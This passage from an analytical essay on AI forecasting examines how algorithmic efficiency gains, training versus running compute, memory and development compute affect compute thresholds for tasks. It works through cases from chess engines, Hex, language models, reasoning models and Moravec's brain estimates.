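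The new figure doesn't confirm the 22,000, because it is also an extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, and the new figure assumes that the curves hold up to 65,000 times that amount.

The result is also very sensitive to the difference between the exponents. If that difference is 25% smaller or larger, and the curves keep their measured height at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain in 2023 falls to 485 or rises to 35,860. A cruder version of the test, which also shifts the measured losses, gives a range from 17 to 2.16 million.

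The statistical error in the exponents is at most 0.001, but a larger source of uncertainty is that researchers may not have found the best way to train a big LSTM. They spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Leaving out dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of the network during training, lowered the loss of one of their own LSTMs from 6.5 to 5.9. Another discovery of that kind could steepen the LSTM's curve and remove much of the extrapolated gain.

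Other studies disagree on whether new designs change the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite several that found little difference between designs, but also cite Droppo and Elibol's work on speech, in which the Transformer's loss fell more steeply than the LSTM's. If that holds for speech recognition generally, the gain would be smaller at the modest accuracy of a 1992 program than at the accuracy people now expect.

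The combined benchmark scale for language models allows a rough check. It assumes that *k*, the capability gained from extra compute, is the same for every method. If newer methods made better use of large amounts of compute, *k* would rise over time. But the estimated yearly declines imply that *k* fell, from about 0.2 for the second Llama family (a 4-fold decline) to about 0.1 for LLaMA 3.1 (a 20-fold decline). This is weak evidence because each family has only a few models, but it does not support the idea that the advantage of new methods always grows with scale.

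The practical conclusion for small compute budgets depends less on extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the algorithmic efficiency gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP was perhaps 20-fold over about a decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years. An easy language task may therefore have become cheaper mainly because of hardware.

### The same models at 63% a year and 0% a year

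If the gain depends on scale, the yearly rate depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues show this with an imaginary developer who builds one Transformer a year, always to the same mixture-of-experts design. Only the compute changes, growing about fourfold a year, as it has for notable models.

The efficiency gain of this series grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 every year when measured against ordinary Transformers, in which the whole network processes every token.

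Nobody invents anything during the series, so the apparent progress comes from bigger budgets alone. The 63% arises because each model is larger than the last and so sits further along two diverging curves. At equal loss, the gap grows as the new method's compute raised to the power β/α − 1. With the fitted exponents that power is about 0.39, and since compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, the gap grows by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

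This matters when someone applies a published rate to a fixed threshold. In the imaginary series, the compute needed for any fixed loss drops once, when the Transformer replaces the LSTM, and then stays constant. A scorer who kept dividing the threshold by 1.63 every year would set it more than 11 times too low after five years.

The catch-up rates for language models don't have this flaw, because they follow the least compute used to reach one fixed score. A decline has to come from better methods, better data or less waste. The longer trend from 2012 to 2023 is more vulnerable to it, since the models kept growing over that period. Gundlach and colleagues think rising compute may explain most of that trend.

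### Did researchers look for methods that suit large budgets?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that progress has favoured large training runs. Economists usually model capability as *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute, so that a better algorithm helps by the same factor at every scale. As an extreme alternative they offer

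$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Suppose *T* is 100. Raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability, from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further, to 1,000, adds no capability until compute also increases.

They also suggest that the pattern may reflect what researchers were looking for. Laboratories expected their budgets to grow, so they had reason to develop methods that work well on large budgets and little reason to look for ones that make the most of a small budget. If compute stopped growing for a long time, the same effort might go into small training runs, as some of it already does in universities.

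Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI forecasting, attributes some software progress to hardware, because more compute allows more experiments and makes compute-intensive methods more attractive. Scott Alexander quotes him on this in the essay *Biological Anchors*.

Some evidence suggests that large efficiency gains are possible for small models when people work on them. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is small by current standards, and the NanoGPT speedrun also used a small model to achieve its 15-fold cut in eight months. Both figures measure time, so they may include gains from fuller use of the chips, and both targets are well above the scale of the LSTM experiments. These results make it less likely that gains at small scale have to be small,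 but they don't refute the finding that gains at 10¹⁶ FLOP have been small.

Why a requirement fell slowly doesn't affect how we score a past threshold. If the requirement at an easy level fell only 20-fold, we correct by a factor of 20. The reason does matter for a task that has had little attention, because its requirement could fall quickly once someone tries to reduce it.

### Crossing old and new chess engines with old and new machines

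Chess offers a way to separate general improvement from adaptation to larger machines. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano divides progress into three parts: bigger computers, better software, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. He proposed two matches:

1. Run the old engine on a machine of its own time, and find the least compute with which the new engine can match it. This measures improvement at the job for which programmers designed the old engine.
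2. Run the new engine on a current machine, and find how much compute the old engine needs to match it. This measures the same improvement plus the adaptation.

In his hypothetical example, the new engine needs 1% of the old machine's compute, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new machine's. The gain would then be 100-fold at the old level of play and 10,000-fold at the new one. If the gain were the same in both matches, one multiplier would cover the whole range.

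Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times more compute to match Stockfish 13. In the comments on *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke reports that Stockfish 13 needed about 30 times less compute to match Stockfish 3. The second figure comes from only ten games, but the two are close enough to suggest that one multiplier works for two versions of the same engine, eight years apart, over a modest range of playing strength.

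A single rate of decline does not hold over longer periods. Christiano used graphs from hippke to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, the engine that won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995. He commented, in a passage quoted in *Biological Anchors*, that modern algorithms would have let an entrant win that title with about 50 times less compute. At that rate, the compute needed halved roughly every four years over the 21 years between the two engines, compared with every 19 months between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13.

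Christiano judged software several times less important than hardware at the 1995 level of performance, because modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than 1,000-fold. At the 2015 level, he thought software was more important than hardware, because nobody can realistically scale the old algorithms up that far.

hippke's tests of Rebel 6 point the same way. With 16 million nodes per move, Rebel played about as well as Stockfish 13 did with 20,000, a gain of 800. Rebel was running at the speed of a 2021 computer, so this is a higher level of play than it reached in the 1990s. The comparison with Christiano's factor of 50 is loose, since both the old and the new engines differ.

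### The four combinations

hippke then rented a server and played Rebel 6 against Stockfish 13 at equal speed. In 1,911 games Rebel managed 18 draws and no wins, which puts it about 941 Elo points behind. hippke rated Stockfish at 3630 under these conditions, so Rebel comes out at 2689. On a 90 MHz Pentium, Rebel's published rating was 2415.

That fills three of the four combinations that Christiano wanted. For the fourth, the table of halvings for Stockfish 8 gives a rating of about 2980 at the speed of a 75 MHz Pentium:

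| | Pentium of the mid-1990s | Modern computer |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2415 | 2689 |
| Stockfish | about 2980 (version 8) | 3630 (version 13) |

The total rise is 1,215 points. Running the new software on the old machine adds 565 points, and running the old software on the new machine adds 274. The remaining 376 points appear only when both change, and they roughly measure Christiano's third part, adaptation to bigger computers. Hardware accounts for 23% of the total rise if we credit those points to software, and 53% if we credit them to hardware.

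These figures are approximate because they mix two rating lists and two versions of Stockfish. Version 13 would have played better than version 8 on the Pentium, so using it there would raise the share for better software and lower the share for adaptation. hippke's figures for the match are also inconsistent. The stated time limit and speed work out at about 3 million nodes per move, or 35 times what Rebel had on the Pentium, but hippke gives 17.5 million, or about 200 times, and wonders why so much compute added only 274 points. At the lower ratio, Rebel gained about 53 points per doubling of compute, close to the usual rule of thumb.

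hippke concluded that hardware's share of progress falls as the period gets longer, from about 50% over ten years to 22% over 25. The ten-year figure relies on the Stockfish 3 comparison, which divided by the wrong total. The corrected share is between a quarter and a third, so there is much less of a trend to explain.

Memory is part of the adaptation that Christiano had in mind, because modern engines keep large tables of positions they have already examined. A commenter on Christiano's post expected memory to account for a lot, but hippke found that table size was worth only a few Elo points for Stockfish.

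Another commenter cited a crossed test in a different field, *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (Fichte and colleagues, 2020). A SAT solver looks for a way to make a logical formula true. Fichte and colleagues ran twenty-year-old solvers on new hardware and modern solvers on twenty-year-old hardware, and found that progress in algorithms had mattered at least as much as progress in hardware. The same comparison in chess also favours software, with a rating of about 2980 for the new engine on the old machine and 2689 for the old engine on the new one. Such tests show which upgrade helps more, but not how the compute ratio changes with problem difficulty.

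### Levels that the old method can't reach

Old methods may stop improving as compute increases. In the discussion that *Biological Anchors* reproduces, Vanessa Kosoy asked whether the search method of traditional chess programs could match AlphaGo at Go with any reasonable amount of extra compute. Mark Xu answered that every algorithm has an "effective compute regime", a range in which more compute makes it better, and that returns diminish steeply above that range. In his view, old and new algorithms perform similarly with little compute, and much of the new one's advantage is that it keeps improving as compute is added.

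Kosoy found it suspicious that compute and performance should keep a smooth relationship across very different algorithms. Xu gave the example of AlphaGo against traditional search on a small budget, but said he didn't know whether it was true. Still, the LSTM results and Rebel fit his description fairly well. If every further doubling of compute were worth 53 points, Rebel would need well over 100,000 times more compute to catch Stockfish 13 at modern speeds, compared with 800 times at the lower level. Each doubling adds fewer points as an engine gets stronger, so Rebel must need even more than that, and possibly no amount would be enough.

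Gundlach and colleagues note in their formal definition that the efficiency gain is undefined when the old method levels off below the target performance. No multiplier can convert a threshold derived from a program that uses such a method into a threshold for a higher level of performance. Someone has to measure the compute requirement again with a program that reaches that level.

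## Which compute should be counted?

Moravec's thresholds are the speeds a machine needs while performing a task. The 44-fold decline for image recognition is in the total operations used to train a network, so dividing a threshold by 44 would adjust a speed requirement by a change in training compute.

The difference in units is the easier problem. Multiplying a speed by a time gives a total, so Moravec's 3 million MIPS for chess, sustained for three minutes, comes to 5.4 × 10¹⁴ instructions per move. But this is running compute, and it doesn't measure how much compute a program needs to learn the game.

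For language models there is a simple formula for each. A model with *N* weights that learns from *D* tokens takes about

$$\text{training compute} = 6ND, \qquad \text{running compute per token} = 2N$$

The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per weight, and training triples that, as it does for image networks. Suppose a better method reaches the same performance with fewer weights or less text:

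| What the better method needs | Training compute | Running compute per token |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, a quarter of the text | 4 times less | Unchanged |
| A quarter of the weights, same text | 4 times less | 4 times less |
| A quarter of the weights, 4 times the text | Unchanged | 4 times less |

A fourfold gain in training efficiency can therefore come with no gain in the efficiency of running the model, or the reverse. EfficientNet-b0 is close to the first row, since most of its 44-fold gain came from making fewer passes over the training images. For a vision threshold like Moravec's, the 18-fold fall in operations per image is the right kind of figure to use.

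### An exchange rate for Hex

Developers can also use more compute in training so that the finished program needs less to run, or the reverse. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much of one kind of compute replaces the other in Hex, a board game in which two players each try to connect two opposite sides of the board with their pieces.

Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself. During a game, the network guides a search through possible continuations. Jones varied the training compute by changing the network's size and how long it trained. He varied the running compute by changing how many positions the search visited, from 1 to 512.

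On a 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training compute removed the need for about 15 times as much running compute at the same playing strength. If *T* is training compute and *R* is running compute, then for a fixed strength

$$R \propto T^{-1.18}$$

because 10 to the power 1.18 is about 15. A hundred times the training would cut the running compute by a factor of 225. The exchange ends when the search visits only one position, since it can't visit fewer.

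Jones expected compute to achieve more during play than in training, and was surprised that compute in one could so easily replace compute in the other. Jones's explanation is that a search during play only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve the network's play in every position it might meet.

Whether the extra training is worth it depends on how often people use the program. If training takes as much compute as playing a million games, ten times the training takes an extra 9 million games' worth of compute and saves 14/15 of a game's compute each time someone plays. The savings make up for the extra training after about 9.6 million games. The same developer, with the same knowledge, might therefore build a program that needs a lot of compute to run for a single match and one that needs little for a phone.

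The rate of 10 to 15 holds for a small game that a network can learn almost perfectly in three hours on one graphics card. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) mentions similar gains from training compute in other board games, Connect Four and Pentago, but cites only Jones for the trade-off between compute for training and compute for running the network.

### Several attempts by a smaller model

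A language model can use more running compute by answering the same question several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.1, the chance of at least one success in *k* = 10 independent attempts is 65%. Ten attempts use as much compute as one attempt by a model with ten times the weights, so the larger model is better only if it succeeds more than 65% of the time on its first try.

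Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, used this relationship to choose the model size, the amount of training text and the number of attempts together. They fitted their formulas to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million weights. When they included the compute used for repeated attempts, the best model was much smaller than under the usual rule of 20 tokens per weight, and it was trained on far more tokens per weight.

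They confirmed the prediction by training such models, all with fewer than a billion weights. Their measure also counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, which is useful only when someone can identify the right attempt. Tests make this easy for programs, but it is hard for essays.

### Chess without search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) moved almost all of the search in chess into training. The researchers took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to evaluate each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. The 15.3 billion evaluations would have taken 8,864 days (about 24 years) run one at a time. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these evaluations. To play, the network rates every legal move and chooses the one with the highest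 rating, without searching through possible replies.

The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level there, but only 2299 when it played mostly against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions that the network might have failed to win, that programs exploit its occasional blunders more, and that the two pools of players may not be comparable. Neither rating is on the same scale as Kasparov's 2850. The program also still used some search, because it consulted Stockfish in clearly won positions, where the network tended to switch between winning plans without finishing the game.

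The network doesn't search, but it still uses about 1.3 trillion operations per move. This assumes two operations per weight per token, with 79 tokens to describe each position and about 30 legal moves to rate. Stockfish 8, slowed to 68 MIPS, executes about 12 billion instructions in three minutes. If an operation is roughly equal to an instruction, the network uses about 100 times as much compute per move as Stockfish, but only about 1/400 of what Moravec's rating for Deep Blue would imply. By the same arithmetic, training the network took about 5 × 10²¹ operations, enough to play four billion moves.

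Other networks can play without search using much less compute. Leela Chess Zero's policy network, the part that proposes a move before any search, did about as well as the transformer in a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran. It took 4 milliseconds per move, compared with the transformer's 57 on the same kind of chip. With search, Leela took 116 milliseconds per move and gained 566 Elo points.

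*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a later Leela network, BT4, as grandmaster-level with one pass per move. In the study's own match, BT4 won 5–0 against a player rated above 2100, a much weaker test than playing grandmasters.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, by contrast, gain ability by using more compute when they run. Before answering, they write out a long chain of intermediate steps, often many times the length of the answer. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in September 2024.

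*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Anson Ho and Arden Berg, Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an older method's compute would have to be multiplied to match a newer method's performance.

1. They fitted a curve that predicts a benchmark score from pretraining compute, using models from the same company.
2. They took the score of a reasoning model, such as o1, and read off the pretraining compute that an ordinary model would need to reach it.
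3. They divided this by the compute used for the ordinary model that o1 was probably built from, GPT-4o.

On a set of difficult science questions, the gain for o1 was about 9. Across several pairs of models and three benchmarks, the gain ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of 10. The additional training probably increased compute by less than 20%.

The training compute required fell almost tenfold, but the models also generated far more tokens. Ho and Berg compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they assume is the same model with reasoning training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as many tokens even with extended thinking turned off, and turning it on multiplied that number by another 10 to 20. Since the compute used to run a model is roughly proportional to the tokens it generates, an answer with extended thinking took about 20 to 60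 times as much compute to run as one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Ho and Berg credit about half of the gain to reasoning training and half to longer thinking, which for a tenfold total means about threefold each. So 10 to 20 times the running compute has about the same effect as three times the pretraining compute. In Hex, 15 times the running compute matched ten times the training compute, so extra thinking replaced much less training here than it did in Hex. The even split probably overstates the effect of reasoning training a little, because the model already wrote more with extended thinking off.

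The exchange rate also depends on the task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, the gain was four times as large on competition mathematics as on the science questions. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning helped very little, for example, in guessing where a photograph was taken. We therefore can't use a rate measured on mathematics to convert a threshold for vision.

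A different rate applies to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a reasoning model practises on problems and learns from its successes. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that matching the gain from 100 times the running compute takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord started from two charts published by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). In one, 100 times the running compute raised the score on a mathematics exam from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times the reinforcement learning raised it from 33% to 66%, about half as much.

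Epoch AI agrees that running compute is often the more efficient of the two to increase, but doubts the figure of 10,000 because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes and the charts had only a few points for estimating a slope. In a separate, smaller-scale study, one reinforcement learning method improved more than twice as fast with compute as another. Both the exchange rate and the requirement itself can therefore change as methods improve.

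Reasoning models have also made the best scores rise faster. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that its index of combined benchmark results had risen by 14 points a year since o1, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. A scorer who records only pretraining compute would credit the whole difference to better methods, although part of it comes from longer answers.

The extra running compute may not be needed for long. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score with 5 million. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold in eight months, but the cost fell only about threefold because each token from the newer model was more expensive. If each token also took more operations, the running compute fell by less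 than the number of tokens did.

Models also use more compute because people give them longer tasks. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt (2026) separates this from using more compute on the same task, and suggests measuring a model's cost as a share of what a person would charge. If a model writes a program ten times as long with ten times the tokens, its efficiency hasn't changed. Scoring a forecast task by task avoids confusing the two, provided the task stays the same from year to year.

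### Knowledge computed in advance

A program can also look up answers that another computer worked out earlier. Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 possible positions, so a program with a table of the best move for each one can play perfectly with a single look-up per turn. Playing this way takes almost no compute, because the work was done when the table was filled. Chess has far too many positions for a complete table, but chess programs use partial ones. An opening book stores good moves for the start of the game, and an endgame table stores the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left.

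The endgame tables now cover all positions with up to seven pieces. hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* gives their size as 140 terabytes and their value as about 50 Elo points. Gaining a point takes far more compute at high ratings. If the tables were worth 50 points at every level, they would therefore replace a lot of calculation in a top engine but very little in one that only has to match a human champion.

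Opening books make even less difference, according to hippke, whose test of Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13 used neither books nor tables.

Trained evaluation networks are harder to leave out because they are part of the program. Ruoss and colleagues note that the network in Stockfish 16 learned from the judgments of an earlier Stockfish that relied on human rules of thumb. Their own transformer then learned from Stockfish 16. Each program in this chain does quickly what the one before it did slowly, and its running compute includes none of that earlier work. (Stockfish 8, the engine in the test against Kasparov's rating, has no such network.)

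Christiano's proposed crossed test of old and new engines asked testers to leave out tables, books and learned rules that took more compute to produce than the old engine's developers had available. He wanted to measure progress from research, and including the products of bigger computers would have exaggerated it. A commenter on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* thought this would exclude most of the progress in Go. The program KataGo can reach a rating of about 2300 on one Go server with a single processor core and almost no search, which older programs couldn't do even on large clusters. But nobody could realistically have trained its network on the computers of twenty years earlier.

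### Why memory belongs beside operations

The table for noughts and crosses shows that memory can replace calculation almost entirely. A threshold in operations per second therefore means little unless it also limits memory. The chess endgame tables take up more than 17 million times the memory of a typical 486, which had 8 megabytes. Even without tables, the transformer's 270 million weights need about a gigabyte at four bytes each.

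Memory also limits how fast a program runs, because the processor has to fetch the numbers it works on. A language model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each has to read all 140 billion bytes to produce one token. On hardware that can read 3 trillion bytes per second, this takes nearly a twentieth of a second, so the model writes about 21 tokens and performs about 3 trillion operations per second. If the hardware can perform 1,000 trillion operations per second, the model uses only 0.3% of that speed, and a faster processor with the same memory would write no faster. Companies reduce the waste by answering many users at once, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them.

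Operations per second can be a poor guide to what a machine can run. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing speed of the chips grew only 2.6-fold. Someone who counted only operations would have underestimated the growth by a factor of 1.8.

### Compute used in development

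Development compute is all the computation used to find a method, including test runs and failed experiments. The result for Stockfish 8 on a 1994 PC excludes it. For Stockfish, development compute includes the test games that developers run for each proposed change on volunteers' computers, through a framework called Fishtest.

These tests need many games because most changes are worth only one or two Elo points. If two thirds of the games are draws, the standard error after *n* games is about 200/√*n* points. The developers therefore need about 40,000 games to reduce the error to 1 point and distinguish a 2-point gain from luck, and about 4 million games to test a hundred such changes.

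At one minute per game, 40,000 games take a modern processor four weeks. A machine that searches 3,000 positions per second takes 43 hours per game, so it would need about 200 years to play them. A company with 200 such machines could have checked one small change per year. It could have played shorter games instead, but it might have chosen changes that only help an engine that can't search far. So the 1994 PC was probably fast enough to run a world-champion program, but its owners didn't have the computers that developers later used to make one.

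This argument is weaker if the important ideas came from thought and the tests only refined them. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, provides some evidence of this from language models. He listed 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and, for each one, added up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced it. Nine needed a negligible number of operations, many because they were faster ways to do exactly the same mathematics. About half would have been possible with no more than the compute used to train GPT-2, or with eight NVIDIA H100 chips.

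The experiments for the original transformer, for example, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight graphics chips. That is little by current standards, but a 1994 PC would have needed about 18,000 years, and a machine that actually ran at Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS would have needed five months. Half of the ideas needed little compute by the standards of a 2020s laboratory, but they may have needed a lot by the standards of the 1990s.

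Barnett counts only published experiments, so his totals leave out failed attempts, earlier work that an idea built on, and later trials at larger scale. But the researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to save it, so they might have made the same discoveries with less. He also counts every improvement equally. If the half that required more compute produced most of the efficiency gain, a laboratory with only the other half would have missed most of that gain.

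Developing algorithmic improvements has also come to use more compute. Among improvements that needed a significant amount, total development compute rose about 2.5-fold a year, while computing speed per dollar rose only 1.3-fold. Some of this growth may have occurred because researchers had more compute available, not because their ideas required it.

For chess, I know of no count like Barnett's, so the split between ideas and testing remains a guess.

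### What a threshold has to state

A compute threshold needs a level of performance, a time per answer, a limit on memory, and a rule for training and development compute. The two chess programs discussed above would score very differently depending on which of these a forecaster included:

| Condition | Stockfish 8, slowed to a 1994 PC | Transformer without search |
|---|---|---|
| Level | About 2850, estimated from games between engines | 2895 against people online, 2299 against programs |
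| Time per move | Three minutes | 0.06 seconds on an AI chip |
| Running compute per move | 12 billion instructions | 1.3 trillion operations |
| Memory | Up to a gigabyte in the test, on a type of PC that had 4 to 8 megabytes | About a gigabyte for the weights |
| Training compute | No network to train | 5 × 10²¹ operations, plus 24 years of Stockfish's time |
| Development compute | Probably millions of test games | Its own experiments, plus the development of Stockfish |

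A rate such as MIPS does not include the time per answer, which is easy to overlook because the rate seems to include it. A computer with a thousandth of Deep Blue's rating could do the same calculation if it had 50 hours for each move.

A forecaster who claims only that some program could do the task on a given machine can leave the compute for training and development unlimited, as long as the forecast makes that clear. But a forecaster who predicts when people will have such a program has to account for the training and development needed to produce it, using the computers available before that date.

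Moravec's description of factory computers comes close to setting a condition on training compute, but he didn't say how long the training would take. One of these computers, with a thousand times the 100 million MIPS he gave for the robot, would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year of training, or a twelfth of that in a month.

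## Is there a fixed compute threshold for a task at all?

Even if a forecaster specifies the performance level, the time per answer, the memory limit and the kind of compute that counts, the threshold still depends on the program. Let *R*(*q*, *t*) be the least running compute that reaches performance *q* with the methods known at date *t*. For chess at Kasparov's level, with three minutes a move, *R* in 1997 was at most 3 million MIPS, Moravec's rating for Deep Blue. By 2016, when Stockfish 8 came out, it was at most 68 MIPS.

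### A requirement that can only fall

*R* never rises, because people who learn a new method can still use the old ones. A new program that needs more compute than the best old one simply leaves *R* where it was. So if *t*₁ is earlier than *t*₂,

$$R(q,t_2) \le R(q,t_1)$$

A quantity that never rises and can't go below zero must approach some limit, *R*∞(*q*). There is also *R*min(*q*), the least compute over all possible programs, including those nobody will ever write. On a given machine this minimum exists, because a program executes a whole number of instructions per answer and any collection of positive whole numbers has a smallest member. Putting these in order,

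$$\text{compute in a successful test} \;\ge\; R(q,t) \;\ge\; R_\infty(q) \;\ge\; R_{\min}(q)$$

A successful test therefore gives only an upper bound on all three quantities. To show that 68 MIPS is the minimum for champion-level chess, someone would have to prove that no program can play at that level with less, and a test covers only one program.

A long period without improvement doesn't show that the compute needed for a task is near its lower limit. The least compute needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy stayed at GoogLeNet's figure from 2014 to 2017, then fell tenfold by 2019.

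The easily proved lower bound for chess is almost useless. A program has to read the position and output a move, which might take 100 instructions. Spread over three minutes, that is about half a millionth of a MIPS. The true minimum lies between that figure and 68 MIPS, a range of more than 100 million to one.

Mathematicians have proved stronger lower bounds for some games, but only for boards of growing size. Levin (2020), in *Fundamentals of Computing*, proves one for Linear Chess, which is played on a single row of squares. He first builds a game in which one player claims that a certain program halts within 2ⁿ steps, where *n* is the length of the program's input, and the other chooses which part of the claim to check next. The first player can force a win if and only if the claim is true. Determining who can win therefore also determines whether the program halts in time, which provably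 takes about 2ⁿ steps. Levin then translates this game into Linear Chess, and cites similar results for chess, Go and checkers on *n* × *n* boards. These results describe how the work grows with the board, but give no figure for the ordinary 8 × 8 board. They also concern perfect judgment of every position, which Kasparov did not have.

### Five candidates for the threshold

People who speak of "the" compute threshold for a task could mean any of five quantities.

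Compute at first success is the amount of compute used by the first program to reach the level. After the success, this amount is fixed, and people can measure it at least roughly. But it depends on the budget as well as the task. Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, wrote that with enough money one could build a machine more than a hundred times faster from the same chips. If IBM had built that machine, it would still have been the first to beat the world champion, but the compute at first success would have been 300 million MIPS, three times Moravec's figure for the whole brain.

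The compute at which a task is first achieved also depends on how many people are looking for the program. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether, if computing power sets the pace of AI, funders should give supercomputers to a few researchers and dismiss the rest. Moravec answered with a small model in which a thousand researchers have machines that start at 100 MIPS and double in power every year, so they reach 100 million MIPS, and human-level AI, in year 20. If the funders keep only ten researchers and give each a supercomputer, those machines reach 100 million MIPS in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do the necessary trial and error by then. Suppose they needed until year 20. Their machines would have doubled six more times, so compute at first success would be 64 times higher than for the thousand researchers, although the task and the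 program are the same.

The compute requirement at the scoring date, *R*(*q*, *t*), falls whenever someone finds a more efficient method. Testers can establish only an upper bound on it, because a known method might perform better than anyone has yet shown.

For a given machine and test, the minimum compute a task requires across all possible programs is fixed. Testers can find an upper bound on this minimum but can't measure it.

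The compute a particular program needs is fixed and measurable. Stockfish 8 will always need the same number of nodes per move to play at a given strength. But that number is specific to Stockfish 8, and another program will need a different number or never reach that strength.

Finally, a forecaster may mean the compute needed to reproduce what the brain's circuits do. Biology partly determines this amount, but the forecaster has to say how closely the program must follow the circuits, and neuroscientists would have to know what the circuits do.

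| Candidate | Is it fixed? | Can it be measured? | Champion-level chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute at first success | Yes, once it has happened | Roughly | 3 to 8 million MIPS |
| Requirement at the scoring date | Only for that date | From above | At most 15,000 MIPS in 2003, at most 68 in 2016 |
| Minimum over all programs | Yes | From above | At most 68 MIPS |
| Compute for a named program | Yes | Yes | About 68 MIPS for Stockfish 8 |
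| Reproducing the brain's circuits | Only for a stated level of detail | Not yet | Unknown |

None of these is at once fixed, measurable and a property of the task alone. The minimum over all programs is closest to what people usually mean when they say a task "needs" some amount of compute, but it is the one that no experiment can find.

### Which of these did Moravec estimate?

Moravec scaled up from the retina by assuming that other brain tissue does about as much computation per unit of volume. His 100 million MIPS is therefore an estimate of the computing power needed to reproduce the brain's circuits with programs about as efficient as the robot-vision programs he knew.

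Two years later, Moravec (2000) explained more clearly in *Ripples and Puddles* that his number assumes imitation at the scale of edge detectors, where a few hundred thousand calculations a second replace a few hundred neurons. Following the brain more closely, for example by representing every neuron, would take more compute, perhaps much more, but the programming would be easier because nobody would have to find an efficient algorithm for what a group of neurons does together. Following it less closely would take less compute but more ingenuity. Moravec allowed that a sufficiently abstract program for humanlike intelligence might run on the computers of 2000, though he thought finding one might be "superhumanly difficult". On this account, there is no single compute threshold for matching the brain, because ingenuity can replace some of the compute, and Moravec's number is one point on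 that trade-off.

The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg chose a finer level of detail in the commentary on Moravec's 1998 paper. He divided the cortex, the brain's outer layer, into about 10⁸ columns of about 100 neurons each. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10¹⁴ links. At 100 signals a second along each link and one instruction per signal, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions a second, or 10 billion MIPS, which is a hundred times Moravec's figure.

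Sandberg also objected that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 1 to 10 million MIPS, which would make Moravec's figure too large.

Moravec replied to Sandberg that counting signals was not a useful measure, because "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". This reply is reasonable, but it undermines the idea of a fixed threshold. If only the final computation matters, there is no reason to stop at the level of edge detectors. The relevant quantity becomes *R*(*q*, *t*), the least compute any known program needs to produce the same result, which falls as algorithms improve. Moravec also told Sandberg that some ways of organising control and learning seemed much better for robots than neural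 networks, since the brain is "stuck with shallow masses of very slow components".

The same applies to the 100 instructions Moravec allowed for detecting an edge. If someone found a way to do it with 50, his method would give 50 million MIPS for the brain, although nothing about the brain had changed. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he said a detection takes "a few hundred" instructions, which would make the retina equivalent to several thousand MIPS, but he kept his estimate for the brain at almost 100 million.

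### Problems with no fastest program

A result in complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much computation problems take, seems to rule out minimums. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. In Levin's version, there is a yes-or-no problem such that, for any program that solves it in *t*(*x*) steps on input *x*, another program solves it in at most a constant times log *t*(*x*) steps. That program can be improved in the same way, and so on without end. The theorem also holds for savings far larger than a logarithm. Levin writes that "there is no even nearly optimal algorithm" for such a problem.

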